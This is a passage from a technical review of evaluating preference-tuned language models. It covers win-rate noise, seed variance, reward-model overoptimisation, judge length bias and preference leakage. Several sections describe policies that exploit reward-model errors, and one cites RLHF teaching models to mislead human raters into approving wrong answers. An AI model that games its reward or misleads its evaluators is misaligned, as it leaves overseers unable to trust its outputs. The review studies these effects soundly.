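MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all use simulated users during training, while Sotopia-RL uses conversations between models. Simulation lets a team return to the same point in a conversation and try another response, which is impossible with a real user. Logs of past conversations cannot fully replace simulation. Zhang proves that if a log leaves out something that affected both an action and its outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the log whether the action even helped or hurt.

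But an unrealistic simulated user can teach the wrong behaviour. In the original speech example, suppose that a fraction q of real users leave when the model asks a question, and that these conversations score zero. The question's average score becomes 0.9(1 − q), which is below the speech's 0.75 if more than one user in six leaves. A simulator that always replies would still teach the model to ask.

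Yu and colleagues' gains persisted when they changed the conversation partner or the judge, trying five models in each role. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to exploit one model, but all five partners may be more cooperative than people.

CollabLLM has the most direct evidence from real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the starting model. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study covered only writing tasks. Its participants were also paid and had agreed to at least eight turns, so they may tolerate more questions than ordinary users.

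A team can use its logs to measure how often real users answer a question, ignore it or leave, and adjust the simulator to match. It should then test the tuned model on a small group of real users, including some with clear requests that need no questions.

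## Checking whether a reported gain is real

Many preference-tuning methods score only one to three points higher than competing methods on a benchmark graded by a language model. A gap of that size can come from the choice of prompts, a lucky training run, the grader's bias toward long answers or a poorly tuned baseline. Simple arithmetic or one extra experiment can often rule out these explanations.

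### Noise in win rates

AlpacaEval, the source of many of these scores, has 805 prompts. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, assembled them from five public test sets while building a simulator of human feedback. If a policy's true win rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With n = 805, a measured win rate of 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 46.5% to 53.5%. At a win rate of 25%, the standard error is 1.5 points.

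The difference between two methods' scores contains the noise of both. But both methods normally answer the same prompts and are compared with the same baseline, so an analyst can subtract one result from the other on each prompt. Prompts where both methods win or both lose then add nothing to the difference.

| Analysis of two win rates near 50% | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
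|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Paired, results differ on 25% of prompts | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Paired, results differ on 10% of prompts | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

In the second row, the results differ on about 201 prompts. A two-point lead means one method won about 109 of these and the other 92. Tossing a fair coin 201 times gives a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

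Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the noise on many benchmarks is close to that in the second row. The noise comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from randomness in the models' answers. The randomness in the answers usually contributes more, and averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

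A model judge adds noise. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that when GPT judged identical responses repeatedly, the results varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench. Published error bars often leave out this kind of noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing in which typical standard errors were 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3 and 4.5 points.

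*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) gives standard errors for five established methods (DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO). On Mistral-7B, their raw AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 3.2% to 5.5%, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the methods are too close to rank. On Llama-3, DPO's 16.8% was about three standard errors above IPO's 11.6%, so that difference is probably real for those two trained models.

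### Variation between training runs

Error bars over prompts describe only one trained model. Training again with another random seed gives a different model, and how much the score changes depends on the set-up. Xie and colleagues warned of differences of 3 to 4 points in their experiments, while *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. A team therefore has to measure the variation in its own set-up.

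Suppose that the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of 1.0 point to a paired difference, the sampling of answers contributes 1.45, and each method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5. With one run per method, the total is

$$\sqrt{1.0^2+1.45^2+2\times1.5^2}\approx 2.8\ \text{points}$$

and a difference has to reach 5.4 points to stand out. Five runs per method divide the last two terms by five, which lowers the total to 1.5 and the threshold to about 3. More runs cannot reduce the first term, because they all use the same prompts.

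Methods can also be compared using pairs of runs that share a seed and a starting checkpoint. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculated the gain from DPO within each of five seeds. One score rose by 0.089 on average, and the standard deviation of the gains was only 0.010. Few papers have such clear results. To pass the usual 5% test, the average gain must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the gains with three pairs of runs, or about 1.2 times with five.

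### When the reward rises and quality falls

A gain can be far larger than the noise and still reflect a flaw in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised responses against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For PPO, the gold score followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same curve to DPO's win rates. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, values chosen for illustration, the gold score is 2.6 at a KL divergence of 25, peaks at 3.1 near 106, and falls to 2.0 at 400.

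Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Quality falls when the reward model's errors favour the kinds of response that optimisation makes common. Random error alone does not explain the fall. If a proxy's errors are normally distributed, independent of quality and equal to it in variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is still a real increase in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, a proxy that adds a constant to every true reward and therefore ranks all responses correctly.

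The pattern still appears in recent work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run with rewards from a written rubric in which the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the best current account of how much optimisation a dataset can support. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

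$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9σ with 100,000. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit by about a fifth and justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

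In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. A curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95% or 96%. With the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. They have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy. The theorem puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict a fall beyond that limit.

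### How exploration can make this worse

Exploration favors unfamiliar responses, for which a reward model's errors are likely to be largest. Suppose that 16 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are normally distributed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, as they might for familiar responses, the top-scoring response is overrated by 0.35 on average. If the standard deviation is 1, as it might be for unfamiliar responses, the top-scoring response is overrated by 1.8 on average. A policy trained on these scores learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

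Judging the response again can correct the mistake, but only if the new judgement comes from people or from a judge that does not share the error. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, the researchers trained a new reward model, and PPO optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran most versions with eight seeds and plotted the gold score against KL divergence.

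In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences when each round's policy restarted from the original model. This held even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 labels, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Training on labels from all rounds worked best. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

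Over-optimised policies were hard to repair. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A team that collects fresh labels should therefore keep the old ones and consider restarting from the original model.

### What model judges favour

The best-known bias of model judges is toward longer answers. Suppose that a tuned policy's better content adds 0.1 to its reward in the Bradley-Terry model and its longer answers add 0.5. Its win rate is 65%, but would be 52% at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this bias. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, and the corrected win rate leaves out the effect of length. Across the models on the leaderboard, the correction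 raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.93 to 0.98.

The correction can still mislead in a particular comparison. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared human and automatic win rates for three styles of GPT-4 response.

| Style of response | Human judges | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
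| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In every row, the raw win rate was closer to the human win rate than the length-corrected one was. People may have preferred some longer answers because they were more informative, or they may share the automatic judge's bias toward length. When the baseline's responses were similar in length to those under test, human and automatic win rates agreed to within about a point. Reporting average length alongside the raw and corrected win rates lets readers see how much of a gain depends on the correction.

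Judges also disagree with people about which response is better. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 agreed with the human winner in 2,298 conversations and picked the other response in 1,102. It called only about 4% of single-turn comparisons ties. If these reversals were random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as about 54%, and a small real gain could go undetected. Systematic reversals are worse because they can rank the wrong method first.

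### When the labeller is also the grader

If one model supplies both the training labels and the final grades, a policy earns higher grades by satisfying that model's biases. In the length example, a judge that adds 0.5 for length trains the policy to write more, then scores the extra length as an improvement. Like Asghari and colleagues' simulation, such an experiment does not show how much of the gain people would notice.

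Using a related model as the grader can cause a similar problem. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) fine-tuned copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on 30,000 responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The three large models then judged the results. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the copies trained on their own responses, with an average bias score of 24% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen. A score of 20% means, for example, that a model wins 60% of comparisons with the related judge and 40% with the other. The bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The main experiment used imitation rather than preference tuning, but preference datasets often contain responses from the same large models.

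### Repeating the comparison with people

Dubois and colleagues trained models with several methods, once on simulated preferences and once on human ones, and evaluated each model with the same kind of judge that had supplied its training preferences. The two resulting rankings, which also included existing models, had a correlation of 0.98. This supports using simulation to choose between methods whose scores are well separated.

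A policy tuned in simulation will not necessarily please people. PPO trained on simulated labels raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but its win rate with human judges was 43%, compared with 44% for the model before PPO. PPO trained on human labels reached 55%.

The simulator also had to be inconsistent to match human annotators. Its training labels came from 13 simulated annotators, and a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. Quality eventually fell as optimisation continued with these labels, as it did with human ones, but it did not fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. That prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but its labels varied much less. A consistent simulated judge can therefore hide over-optimisation that would appear with human labels.

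In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2 to label pairs for online training, Gemini Pro for automatic evaluation and human raters for the final comparison. On Reddit summaries, raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, with the rest tied. IPO and SLiC showed similar gaps. The paper also groups the raters' scores by response length, so readers can compare responses of similar length.

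Human checks need not be very expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people evaluate one model on all 805 prompts. A team needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true head-to-head win rate of 60%, and about 800 for a rate of 55%. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that raters with limited time approved more incorrect answers after RLHF, so factual tasks also need a check against known answers.

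### Setting up a fair comparison

Two methods being compared should receive the same number of labels from the same source. Guo and colleagues' human results are convincing about which trained policy was better, but less so about why, because the experiment changed the judge, the number of judgements and the source of the responses together. The offline runs used existing human labels, while the online runs used labels from PaLM 2. With 128 pairs per batch, the online run would have used about 512,000 new judgements by step 4,000, around when it overtook offline DPO.

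Sampled responses and computing time should be counted the same way for a method and its baseline. If reward-model scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses scores on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A method that trains on that response should be compared with a baseline that can also choose from 16. Total computing time should include generation, judging and any extra networks.

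The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each score has 1.25 points of independent noise. The best score will be about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. If the new method gets ten attempts and the baseline gets one, this luck is enough to produce a typical published gain. Choosing the settings on separate prompts and reporting the final test once avoids this.

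In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave several offline methods the same initial fine-tuning stage and a comparable β. These changes improved two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT. Results then depended more on whether a loss compared two responses or scored each separately than on the formula for the score.

A single setting of β can also favour one method by accident. In the illustration with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the same method scores 2.6, 3.1 or 2.0 depending on how far training moves it from the starting model. A fair comparison therefore tests each method at several values of β and several checkpoints, and plots the independent judge's score against KL divergence. If one method scores higher at every divergence, it has a real advantage on that task. A lead that appears only at the final checkpoint may just mean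 that training stopped at a better time.

These curves are best for comparing methods that optimise in similar ways. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO used much more KL divergence than choosing the best of n samples to reach the same gold score, so comparing those two at equal divergence is unfair. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score.

### What the win rate leaves out

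A tuned policy can win more comparisons while getting worse at other tasks. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO with β = 0.01 had the highest AlpacaEval win rate on Llama3-8B, 64.5% against 63.4% for the paper's proposed method, but it scored 1.5% lower on average on general-ability benchmarks. The comparison between the two methods therefore depends on whether the team chooses β by win rate alone.

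Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. DPO's win rate was 27 points higher than GRPO's on Reddit posts (89.9% and 62.6%), but the two were about equal on news articles (58.1% and 58.8%).

They also measured variety by generating 16 summaries of each text. Their semantic measure is one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, so identical summaries score zero. It was 0.46 after training to imitate Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO. Training with offline methods on preference pairs that favoured a larger model's news summaries gave high win rates on news but reduced variety to 0.07 or 0.08. About 10% of these summaries followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of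 human summaries. The model judge did not penalise this because each summary read well alone, so someone has to read many responses together to notice the problem.
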